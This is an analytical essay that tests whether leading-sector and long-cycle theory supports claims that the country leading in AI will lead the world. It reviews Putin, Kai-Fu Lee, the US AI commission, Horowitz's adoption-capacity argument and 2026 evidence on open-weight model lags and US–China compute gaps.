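# Arguments that artificial intelligence is the next leading sector and source of global hegemony

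## How a leading industry is said to make a leading power

Since 2017, politicians, investors, government commissions and scholars have argued that the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will lead the world. Vladimir Putin made the best-known statement of this view. A 2024 IMF book review repeats the economic version, that AI resembles electricity and could produce the next economic superpower.

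Penicillin and the shipping container changed the world, but few people would explain American power by either, so the claim that leadership in one technology decides which country leads needs an argument. The political scientists George Modelski and William R. Thompson gave a detailed one in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), before the present interest in AI. They argued that surges of economic innovation, closely linked to global war, determine which state leads.

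A *leading sector* is a new industry that grows very fast by using a new technology and, according to the theory, drives the growth of a whole era. Cotton textiles in eighteenth-century Britain are the standard example. *Hegemony* means one state's leadership of the international system, resting on economic and military superiority. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, says that great powers have become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Modelski and Thompson prefer to speak of world or system leadership, by which they mean something narrower. In *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, Thompson (2012) denies that the process produces world hegemony. In his account, it gives a state first place in long-distance trade and a chance to shape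 the rules of that trade, but not rule over its neighbours. Portugal in 1517 and the United States in 1945 both count as leaders in this sense, although the American lead was far larger.

The theory also uses two units of time, the *K-wave* and the *long cycle*. The K-wave is named after Nikolai Kondratieff, a Russian economist who in the 1920s found signs of long swings in the prices and output of Britain, France and the United States. Modelski (2012), in *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System*, ties each wave to one cluster of leading sectors. These new industries grow along an S-curve over fifty to sixty years, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. A long cycle lasts roughly a century, during which one world power rises and declines, and contains two K-waves. Modelski concedes that mainstream economists remain wary of K-waves. He also warns against looking for them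 in national income figures and says they appear instead in the output of particular industries.

### Rostow's sectors and Vernon's products

The theory draws on two older ideas from economics. The American economic historian Walt Rostow argued in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) that an economy never grows evenly. At any time, a few sectors expand much faster than the rest and stimulate others, as the railways did by buying iron, coal and machinery. Every such sector eventually slows, so growth continues only if another replaces it. Following Rostow, Thompson argues that an economy grows fast only while its new industries more than offset the drag from its old ones.

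Rostow's sequence does not explain why one country gets the new industry first, or why it later loses it. The economist Raymond Vernon supplied a mechanism for both in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (1966). He assumed that firms in all advanced countries have equal access to science but differ in how close they are to customers who want something new. Americans then had about twice the average income of Western Europeans, and American labour was expensive, so American firms were the first to see a market for the home washing machine or the fork-lift truck. They also made the new product at home at first, because its design was still changing, they needed quick contact with suppliers and buyers, and with few or no rivals they could ignore small differences in cost.

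Later the design becomes standardised, mass production begins and cost starts to matter. Demand grows abroad, American firms open factories there to avoid losing those markets, and in time the foreign factories may export back to the United States. Vernon limited the hypothesis to labour-saving goods and goods for people with high incomes, and he was explaining where firms put their factories, not world order. Modelski and Thompson describe a similar pattern of early monopoly and later spread, but among states rather than firms, and with decades of war between the two stages.

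### From innovation to world leadership and back

In their chapter *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Thompson and the political scientist Karen Rasler argue that radical innovations come in clusters and appear in one economy before they spread. For a while that economy has no competitors in its new industries, so it earns *monopoly profits*, the unusually high profits that a pioneer makes until others can copy it.

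The profits then pay for military reach, mostly navies and lately air and space forces, because a trading power has to protect distant routes. Rasler and Thompson count a state as a global power if it has at least a tenth of total ocean-going naval strength and operates beyond its own neighbourhood, and as the world power if it has half or more. Only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have reached the higher threshold in the past five centuries.

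A new economic leader unsettles the old order, and the states near the top fight over whose preferences will govern the world economy. Rasler and Thompson count five such global wars since 1494, treating the two world wars as one. The lead economy can afford to finance a coalition, and the main challenger has lost every time. The old leader sometimes loses its place to an ally. Britain entered one of these wars as the junior partner of the Dutch and came out as the senior partner, and the United States later displaced Britain in the same way.

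After victory, the leading power gradually loses its lead. Other countries copy the new technologies and sometimes improve on them, while the industries themselves yield less and less. At home, firms whose old products still make money see little reason to gamble on untried ones until it is too late. Rasler and Thompson argue that a state becomes overcommitted because it has already begun to decline. They disagree with Robert Gilpin, who stresses the cost of protecting the world economy, and Paul Kennedy, who stresses commitments that outgrow a state's resources.

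The evidence is thin for so broad a theory. Rasler and Thompson's statistical tests link growth in leading sectors to economic leadership and then to naval strength, but they cover only Britain and the United States in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Four world powers and five wars are few cases from which to infer a cycle. Other scholars, including Joshua Goldstein and Brian Pollins, see only a loose connection between growth and war, because prosperity gives a state the money to fight but the state may not use it that way.

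### Why the waves come in pairs

Modelski and Thompson list nineteen waves, starting with printing and paper in tenth-century China. The table shows only the industrial waves, with dates from Thompson (2016), in *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*. The last row and the question mark beside the United States come from his 2012 article.

| Wave | Leading sectors | Start-up | High growth | Lead economy |
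|---|---|---|---|---|
| K15 | Cotton, iron | 1740–1763 | 1763–1792 | Britain |
| K16 | Railways, steam | 1792–1815 | 1815–1850 | Britain |
| K17 | Steel, chemicals, electrics | 1850–1873 | 1873–1914 | United States |
| K18 | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics | 1914–1945 | 1945–1973 | United States |
| K19 | Information technology | 1973–2000 | 2000–2030 | United States? |
| K20 | Unknown | 2030–2050 | 2050–2080 | Unknown |

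Each pair of waves forms around a period of major war. The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars coincide exactly with the start-up phase of the railways, and the world wars with that of motor vehicles. The ascent wave, such as cotton and iron, lifts one economy above its rivals and helps to bring on the war. The war exhausts most of the other participants, but the victor profits from it and goes on to pioneer another cluster of industries. During this catch-up wave, other economies narrow the gap.

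Thompson adds the hypothesis that the catch-up wave might transform the economy more because the earlier innovators have to start with existing conditions. British industry, for example, began with horses, charcoal and water power and only later came to depend on coal.

The United States is the clearest example of the whole sequence. Between 1873 and 1914, steel, chemicals and electrical goods gave it the industrial base for its part in the world wars. Motor vehicles, aviation and electronics were in their start-up phase during those wars. The assembly line made cars quick and cheap to build, and petroleum made them cheap to run. Thompson reports that the United States controlled about half of the world's known petroleum by the start of the Second World War. Meanwhile, the armed forces were buying trucks, aircraft and radio equipment in enormous numbers.

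Victory in the Second World War gave the United States the chance to write international rules, and the International Monetary Fund, the GATT trade agreement and the United Nations date from those years. Modelski (1995), in *The Evolution of Global Politics*, puts the American share of world sea power at between 71 and 100 percent from 1945 to 1973. The new industries grew fastest in the same period, and by 1973 German and Japanese firms were selling cars and electronics to Americans.

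The American case fits the argument, but Europe and Japan lay in ruins in 1945. It is hard to tell from a single example how much of the American lead came from cars and electronics and how much from the destruction of factories elsewhere.

### Where AI would fall

If the high-growth phase of information technology runs from 2000 to 2030, AI could be the last stretch of that wave or the beginning of the next. Thompson reproduces a 1991 table by the technology analyst Nebojsa Nakicenovic that lists AI, biotechnology and space transport among the systems emerging between 1980 and 2060. In Nakicenovic's scheme, the systems that emerge in one period dominate the following one, which would make AI the technology of the next wave.

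The theory's implications for AI depend on whether AI belongs to the information technology wave or the one after it. Information technology is the ascent wave of a new pair, and Modelski holds that the home of the ascent wave has been a leading indicator of the next world leader. He places this wave's home in California and Seattle. If AI belongs to this wave, then leading in AI is the kind of achievement that makes a world power, and the United States would be on course for a second term as world leader, as Britain was in the eighteenth century. If AI belongs to the next wave, the ascent and much of the contest for leadership would come before AI's fastest growth, and AI would be the industry in which rivals catch up. The popular claim that the winner in AI will lead the world fits the theory much better if AI belongs to the earlier wave.

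Modelski and Thompson did not name AI as the next leading sector. Modelski expected the new wave around 2030 or a little before, a date he admitted was arbitrary, and guessed that it would bring a "wired world" running on clean energy. He thought the United States was its most likely home, but considered China a serious rival because it had many internet users and led the search for clean energy. If the old pattern holds, Rasler and Thompson's timetable puts the next phase of global war between 2030 and 2050. Modelski dated its start to 2026, though he thought a community of democracies could find a substitute for fighting. Rasler and Thompson did not claim to know whether the pattern would hold. They said it might break if, for example, no single economy could monopolise the profits of innovation any longer.

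Thompson later gave energy a place beside innovation, arguing in a 2012 article that the shifts to coal and then to petroleum strengthened the effects of the innovations that came with them. In 2016 he added that without cheap energy a new technology may never spread beyond rich buyers, and he scored the lead economies on trade, technology and energy. The Netherlands (peat and wind), industrial Britain (coal) and the United States (petroleum and electricity) led in all three. These are also the countries that scholars most readily recognise as leaders.

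On this argument, the next leader will probably be a country with plenty of cheap energy, and perhaps the first to move beyond fossil fuels. Thompson expected that move to take most of the century, which made a change of leader in the meantime less likely. He also allowed that there might never again be a single lead economy, in which case the waves could flatten out. In 2012 he saw no new engines to match steam and petrol, unless computers count as engines of a different kind.

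### An industry or a general-purpose technology

People who compare AI to electricity are treating it as a *general-purpose technology*, which is a different concept from a leading sector. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, is used across most of the economy and leads to further inventions. A leading sector is an industry made up of firms, and researchers can measure its output, its growth rate and each country's share of it. Cotton spinning was central to a leading sector but had little use outside textiles. Electricity fits both concepts, since the makers of electrical equipment formed a leading sector and factories and households everywhere used the current.

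AI may also turn out to be both a leading industry and a general-purpose technology. The companies that build the models and chips form an industry, but hospitals, banks and farms outside it use the models too. Monopoly profits go to the country where the producers are, while any country that uses a general-purpose technology well can benefit from it, even if it invented none of it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this difference to argue that leading-sector theory is a mistaken account of the industrial revolutions.

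### The four premises

Anyone who wants to get from AI to world leadership by Modelski and Thompson's route has to accept four premises.

1. *AI is the technology that drives this era's growth and power.* It has to do for the present what cotton or motor vehicles did for their time, and do it more than energy or any other candidate.
2. *One country can dominate it.* If several countries pioneer AI together, no one of them collects the monopoly profits.
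3. *That lead pays off early and lasts.* The profits have to arrive before imitators do, and in amounts large enough to matter to a state.
4. *It turns into military and political leadership.* For each world power on Modelski and Thompson's list since 1494, a global war completed this step.

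## What Putin, Kai-Fu Lee and the US commission on AI claimed

### Putin's open lesson

Vladimir Putin said on 1 September 2017 that whoever takes the lead in AI "will be the ruler of the world" (as translated by SBS News in *Putin: Leader in AI will rule world*, 2017). He was giving an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on the first day of the Russian school year, which the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. He also told them that AI brings huge opportunities and threats that are hard to predict.

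The sentence comes from press reports. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI. He sounds in them like the leader of a country afraid of falling behind. He told the children that some countries had far more people than Russia and others had better technology, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty.

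People who quote Putin's famous sentence that whoever leads in AI will rule the world usually leave out that he also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. He promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. Some news outlets nevertheless reported that Russia meant to take over the world with AI. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected this reading within days. Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side that lost its drones would have to surrender.

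Putin assumed that AI is the decisive technology and that a lead in it brings world power, but he gave no reason for either claim. His warning about monopoly implies that one country could dominate AI, but he did not discuss how long its lead would last. His drone forecast comes closest to explaining how AI would bring power. It differs from Modelski and Thompson's theory, in which a new industry earns the money that pays for a navy, because Putin expected drones to win wars directly. His promise to share know-how fits their theory badly, because a pioneer that gave its technology away would lose its monopoly profits. But he may have promised less than it seems, since a country can sell nuclear reactors abroad and keep the expertise to build them.

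### Kai-Fu Lee's age of implementation

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China, made the economic argument that Putin left out. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) he predicted that China would soon match the United States in developing and using AI, and might overtake it. Lee had a stake in the outcome because his venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, invests almost entirely in China, and AI is its largest field.

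Lee's argument starts from deep learning, a method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He considered it the only real breakthrough in the field's sixty years, and thought most of what newspapers reported as new advances was this method applied to new problems, such as approving loans or diagnosing cancer. In his view, AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. *The Four Waves of A.I.* (Lee, 2018), a magazine essay drawn from his book, compares the moment to the period when people were learning to use electricity for lighting, cooking and trains.

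AI had also moved from an age of expertise to an age of data. Once everyone knows the algorithm, its accuracy depends mostly on how many examples it learns from. Average engineers with a lot of data can therefore outdo elite researchers who have less.

Lee names four inputs that decide who does well in these conditions: plentiful data, tenacious entrepreneurs, AI scientists and a helpful government. He gives China the advantage in all of these except elite scientists. In a talk the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018), he guessed the world had about a thousand top experts and said the United States had ten for every one in China. But he thought China had more of the hundred thousand or so ordinary experts, who are good enough to build products.

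His estimate for data was even rougher. He estimated that a Chinese company has three or four times as many users as an American one, and that each user produces three or four times as much data because people in China pay, shop, order meals and rent bicycles by phone. Lee rounded the result to a tenfold advantage. This holds only if data from American companies' foreign users is of little use, an assumption Lee defended in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*. He granted that Google probably had more users than Tencent, which owns the messaging and payment app WeChat, but argued that data from Estonia might not help Google in India.

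The "four waves" of Lee's essay have nothing to do with K-waves. They are four kinds of application, all growing at once:

- *Internet AI* learns from clicks and purchases which advertisement or news item to show.
- *Business AI* finds patterns in the records of banks, hospitals and other organisations.
- *Perception AI* adds cameras and microphones, as in face recognition and voice assistants.
- *Autonomous AI* moves and handles things, as in driverless cars and fruit-picking robots.

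Lee cited an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030. About two thirds of the gain would go to China ($7 trillion) and the United States ($3.7 trillion), though PwC's study gave the second figure for North America as a whole. PwC did not derive these figures from Lee's four inputs, so they illustrate his argument more than they support it.

Lee expected the United States and China to pull too far ahead for any other country to catch up. A better product attracts more users, whose data improve it further, and the profits and data draw the best engineers to the same few companies. Britain, France and Canada have good researchers but, in his view, too few users and too little investment. Lee's argument supports the premise that a lead lasts, in more detail than Putin or the American commission offered. But it implies two dominant countries,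 and Modelski and Thompson's theory requires one.

Lee told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States and China would "co-lead" in separate digital worlds, where a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers takes nothing from an American one. When a listener asked how AI would affect the global distribution of power, he said he had not thought deeply about it. His book predicts that China's political, cultural and ideological influence will grow with its economy, but he saw unemployment and inequality as the real AI crisis, far more important than which country won. He thought AI might be able to replace 40 to 50 percent of American workers by about 2035.

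### Does implementation fit the theory?

Lee appears to contradict leading-sector theory. He told IEEE Spectrum that the discoverer's "huge edge" belonged to the age of discovery, and he expected the greatest benefit to go to a country that had invented little of deep learning. One would expect a general-purpose technology to enrich countries that use it even if others invented it.

Leading-sector theory is about new industries, and the country that makes a discovery may not be the first to build an industry on it. Vernon attributed the early American lead in washing machines to closeness to customers rather than better science. Lee puts Chinese companies in a similar position with phone-based services. They would be pioneers too, and their data would protect their monopoly profits. Much of what Lee calls implementation is therefore the growth of a leading industry. The PwC figures are broader,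 since they cover whole economies, including firms that only use AI.

Lee said the prediction also depended on there being no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning. He thought one was possible, though hard to predict, and that it would probably put the United States ahead. He also believed that AI could not be creative or work across several fields at once. Within five years, American companies were selling language models that wrote prose, computer programs and answers to questions in almost any field. These models need enormous computing power, which Lee mentioned as a requirement but did not count among his four inputs.

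### The commission's report

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president on developing AI for the country's security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The other thirteen members included executives from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google, companies that stood to gain from more government spending on AI.

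The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) calls American technological predominance "the backbone of its economic and military power". It says this predominance is under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. This argument is close to Modelski and Thompson's account of how world powers rise and decline.

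The commissioners mostly argue that AI matters. They deny that it is even comparable to electricity, yet they describe it with Thomas Edison's phrase for electricity, "a field of fields." They also concede that leadership in AI is necessary but not sufficient for technological leadership, and say the United States must also lead in microelectronics, biotechnology, quantum computing, 5G, robotics, 3D printing and energy storage. This list resembles the clusters of industries that make up a K-wave, and it weakens the claim that AI alone determines who leads.

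The commissioners address whether a lead would last in one sentence of the executive summary, where they write that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". They give no evidence for this there. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, at the front of the same report, Schmidt and Work describe AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly" and expect criminals and terrorists to use it. The two statements are compatible if only a few companies and states can afford the largest breakthroughs while the resulting tools spread to everyone, a possibility that worries Schmidt and Work. In that case, a leader would have to keep paying for new breakthroughs as the old ones lost their value.

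The letter also gives reason to doubt that one country can dominate AI. Schmidt and Work point out that the United States no longer made the most advanced chips. A single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of them. Part of the industry and its profits was therefore already outside the United States, the supposed leader.

Some of the commissioners' advice is meant to keep the American AI industry ahead, in line with leading-sector theory. The rest is meant to help Americans, especially those in government, use AI that already exists.

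| Recommendation | Target or means | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Make advanced chips in the United States | Perhaps $35 billion; stay two generations ahead of China | Keep the lead |
| Fund non-defence AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026 | Keep the lead |
| Control exports of chip-making equipment | Joint controls with allies | Delay imitators |
| Attract and train AI experts | Visa reform, thousands of fellowships | Both lead and diffusion |
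| Train technologists for government | A Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve | Diffusion |
| Share computing power and data | A national research infrastructure | Diffusion |
| Use AI throughout the armed forces | Readiness by 2025 | Diffusion |

Much of the report is advice on diffusion. Schmidt and Work call the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to the government buying, building and using AI for national security. The commissioners warn that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopt AI faster, so success in the laboratory would not be enough. They also expect AI itself to strengthen the armed forces, through faster intelligence work, cyber defence and drone swarms. Like Putin, they leave out the step in which a new industry's profits pay for the armed forces.

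### Allison and Schmidt

Schmidt had already made much of this case with the political scientist Graham Allison in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). In an earlier version, The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, Allison was the only named author and thanked an anonymous leader in the technology industry. Schmidt also chaired the commission, so the essay and the commission should not count as two independent opinions.

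Allison and Schmidt cite many indicators to support their warning. People in China spent fifty dollars by phone for every dollar Americans spent that way. China filed two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, and it was producing 185,000 computer science graduates a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. Allison and Schmidt admit that patents vary in quality and that China was behind in breakthrough papers. Like Lee, whose book they cite, they expect China to win if the decade is one of implementation and the United States to win if it is one of breakthroughs. They also write that brainpower matters more than computing power in AI. Less than a year later, in his letter for the commission, Schmidt stressed how fast the need for computing power was growing.

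To support the step to military power, the earlier version quotes Mark Esper, then the US secretary of defence, who said that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive advantage on the battlefield "for many, many years". Allison's example is the submarine. Germany led in developing it and understood its power before Britain did, and in 1914 one German submarine sank three British cruisers in a morning. Germany lost the war, so the example is better evidence that a new weapon can surprise an enemy than that it gives a lasting advantage.

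Schmidt's timeline for China overtaking the United States has also changed. In 2017 he predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025, as Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding note in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. The National Interest essay gave the United States a narrow lead for another five years, and the commission then gave the timeframe as the next decade.

Jeffrey Ding names the commission's report and Allison and Schmidt's essay as work that follows the leading-sector template. The resemblance is clear, but none of the essay's fifty-eight notes cites Modelski or Thompson, and neither the commission's executive summary nor the letter from its chairs mentions them. Allison's historical model is the rivalry between a rising and a ruling power that Thucydides described. Lee took his comparison with electricity from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The writers probably share an intuition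 about technology and power and have not applied the theory, which would explain why monopoly profits and global war hardly appear in their arguments.

### Official language in Beijing and Washington

China's government had announced its ambition to lead in AI before Putin spoke. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Lee calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to build a "first-mover advantage". The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

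A country that hopes to catch up in three years could still be called a first mover, though not in the ordinary sense, if the most valuable AI industries did not exist yet. It could start the research late and still be first in the market. Lee's argument about implementation relies on the same hope.

Observers disagree about how much funding the plan had. Allison and Schmidt describe massive government funding for particular projects. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that, as far as he knew, the State Council had attached no funds to it. In his experience, the plan worked by setting a tone, and banks became more willing to buy AI software after reading it. The government also chose five companies as national champions, which, according to Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), gave them a privileged position in setting technical standards.

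In July 2018, Xi Jinping told a BRICS business forum in Johannesburg that mechanisation, electrification and information technology had each transformed the world, and that AI and other new technologies were doing so again. This comparison with earlier industrial revolutions supports the premise that AI drives this era's growth, but it leaves open whether one country can dominate the technology or keep its lead.

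The Trump administration went further in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". According to the plan, the United States is competing for global dominance in AI, and the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration thus asserted, or at least implied, all four premises.

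The point about standards adds to the older arguments. Other countries that build their services on American chips and models may find it expensive to switch, so the administration wanted to export complete American AI systems to allies. Modelski and Thompson expect the spread of a technology to reduce the leader's advantage, but here the leader spreads it deliberately to keep customers dependent. The plan also criticised large organisations for being slow to adopt AI, much as the commission had four years earlier.

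In *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, Mazarr (2026) reports wide agreement among American strategists that technological leadership is one of the main elements of the rivalry with China, and perhaps its centrepiece. After years of leaving the matter largely alone, he writes, the US government has responded with investments and export controls. The debate has since turned to whether a lead can last. The Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud computing and frontier research, and so secure lasting geopolitical dominance. The report argues that this belief is badly overconfident.

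## Horowitz on whether a lead in AI can be kept

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked how long a country could keep a military lead in AI before others copied it. He opened with Putin's statement that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but argued that a lead might last or might soon disappear, depending on where militarily useful AI comes from, what it costs and whether armed forces can reorganise themselves to use it.

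Horowitz considered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as the Go program AlphaGo. He expected these to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades.

### An enabler, not a weapon

Horowitz classes AI as an enabling technology, which he also calls a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than as a weapon. He describes three broad military uses: steering a vehicle or a swarm of drones without human supervision, sorting information such as hours of drone video, and helping commanders coordinate a battle. The image recognition that tags holiday photographs can also search drone footage.

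An enabling technology changes the balance of power only through how people use it. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move an army quickly. Horowitz therefore distinguishes a new technology from a *military innovation*, a major change in how armed forces organise themselves and fight. In 2018 he knew of no use of AI that counted as one.

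### The British aircraft carrier

Horowitz uses his *adoption capacity theory* to predict how such innovations spread. According to the theory, the more money and reorganisation an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the longer those who master it keep their advantage. The financial requirement depends partly on the price of each piece of hardware and whether the technology has a commercial version. The organisational requirement depends on how far an armed force must change its idea of its main job and whether the change threatens its highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

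The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals had built their careers on them. The admirals saw the carrier mostly as a way to launch spotter aircraft for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

Even after everyone knew the best way to use an aircraft carrier, few countries managed to do so. Carriers are so expensive that only rich and powerful states buy them, and launching, recovering and coordinating the aircraft is very difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had been trying for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

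Britain never gained most of the carrier's military benefit, whereas the pioneers in Modelski and Thompson's theory benefit from their lead before losing it. Horowitz feared that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI, because the strongest armed forces see the least reason to change. He cited a warning sign from the US Navy, which had tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. Instead of developing an armed aircraft from it, the navy bought a refuelling drone to support piloted aircraft.

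### Two ways for military AI to spread

Horowitz argues that if armed forces mostly used the same AI as shops, banks and factories, companies in many countries would develop or copy it for profit. Some would publish their work, as Google did in 2015 when it released its TensorFlow software. Training an algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, but running it takes far less, and the trained algorithm can spread like other software. Governments could get the technology from companies in their own countries. Horowitz thinks companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or at least fast followers.

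In that case, first-mover advantages would shrink. The major armed forces would have systems of similar quality and might compete on numbers instead, for example with large swarms of cheap drones. They would also compete on organisation. In 1940 Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better plan for using them together.

A lead would last longer if the most valuable military uses of AI had no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates a whole battle faster than people could. Building it might require classified information and parts that nobody sells, and it would need more protection against hacking and deception than most commercial software does. Rivals would have to steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or work out how to copy it from what they could observe. Competition would also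 be mostly among countries that are already strong, such as the United States, China and Russia.

Very expensive computing would have a similar effect, even on AI with civilian uses. If companies in most countries could not afford to train the best systems, the technology would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. The strongest countries would gain most, but the leader among them could still lose its lead. If the Chinese armed forces were more willing than the American ones to let algorithms manage a battle, they might gain an advantage in Asia without better technology.

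Horowitz did not say whether a lead in AI was more likely to last or to fade. He expected governments to race in both cases. If a lead could be kept, they would fear falling behind for good, and if it could not, they would have to keep advancing just to stay level. Progress in AI is harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so he thought governments would assume the worst about their rivals.

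### Steel and chemicals instead of the Moon

Horowitz argues that if AI is mainly commercial, companies and countries all over the world will compete in it. He prefers to compare this competition to that of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States competed in steel, chemicals, petroleum and electricity. People often compare it instead to the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes, with the goal of landing on the Moon. Horowitz still sees some use in talk of a space race if it makes officials pay attention.

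These are largely the industries of Modelski and Thompson's K17 wave, for which they name the United States as the lead economy. Horowitz chose the period for its many competitors and Modelski and Thompson for its single winner, but both descriptions can be true, because one country can finish well ahead after several have competed hard for decades. The analogy therefore gives good reason to expect broad competition in AI but little reason to expect that no country will dominate it.

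Jeffrey Ding cites Horowitz's article as another work that follows the leading-sector template, and parts of it do. Horowitz writes that no country can keep military superiority for long without an economic basis. He also says competition in commercial AI is about building new industries and having the leading companies at home. Like Modelski and Thompson, he asks how soon others will copy the pioneer.

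But Horowitz calls AI a general-purpose technology, gives more credit to good users than to inventors, and never claims that one country will monopolise it. He also leaves out the step in which a new industry's profits pay for military power. Ding's label fits Horowitz's question about first movers much better than it fits his answer, which is close to Ding's emphasis on diffusion.

### How far behind China is in late 2026

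By late 2026, there was enough evidence to check some of Horowitz's conditions. One measure is how long the best *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take to match the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay using a common index of test scores. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

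On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the gap keeps growing until a better open model appears. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model in October, before releasing the weights, only one model scored higher on another index.

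These delays have gone up and down since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. American companies have stayed ahead, but only by months. Their real lead may be larger, because Raschka could not count models that companies keep private.

The delay also seems to be longer in cyber, which has obvious military uses. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Neither comparison covers AI that armed forces have built in secret, which Horowitz expected to be the hardest to copy.

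A lead of a few months can still earn a lot of money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. But they judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that had produced this revenue, at a fraction of the cost. They therefore asked whether AI models would become a commodity, which would ruin the leading companies' profit margins. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. This evidence seems to show more clearly that a lead is profitable early on than that the profits last.

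China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and records of Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about fourteen times as much.

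Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. That would be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

The gap between the two countries appears much smaller when all data centres are counted, not just the largest sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimated total capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. China's main shortage is of advanced chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the total computing power of Huawei's chip production at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of memory chips to ease by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's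 advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

American export controls maintain part of this lead by restricting what Huawei can make and what Chinese companies can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

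Horowitz argued that rapid copying would make a lead in AI harder to keep, while very costly computing would make it easier. In late 2026 both conditions were present. Chips and data centres spread slowly, but models spread within months, and Moonshot came close to the best American models despite China's shortage of chips. An advantage in computing has not kept rivals far from the frontier. It may matter more for how widely a country can use AI, since every running copy of a model needs computing power. A country with few chips can match a rival's best model but run far fewer copies of its own.

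The competition also involves fewer countries than Horowitz expected. Every model in Raschka's comparison comes from the United States or China. Companies and armed forces elsewhere can follow by downloading the open models, but using them doesn't make these countries leaders in building AI.

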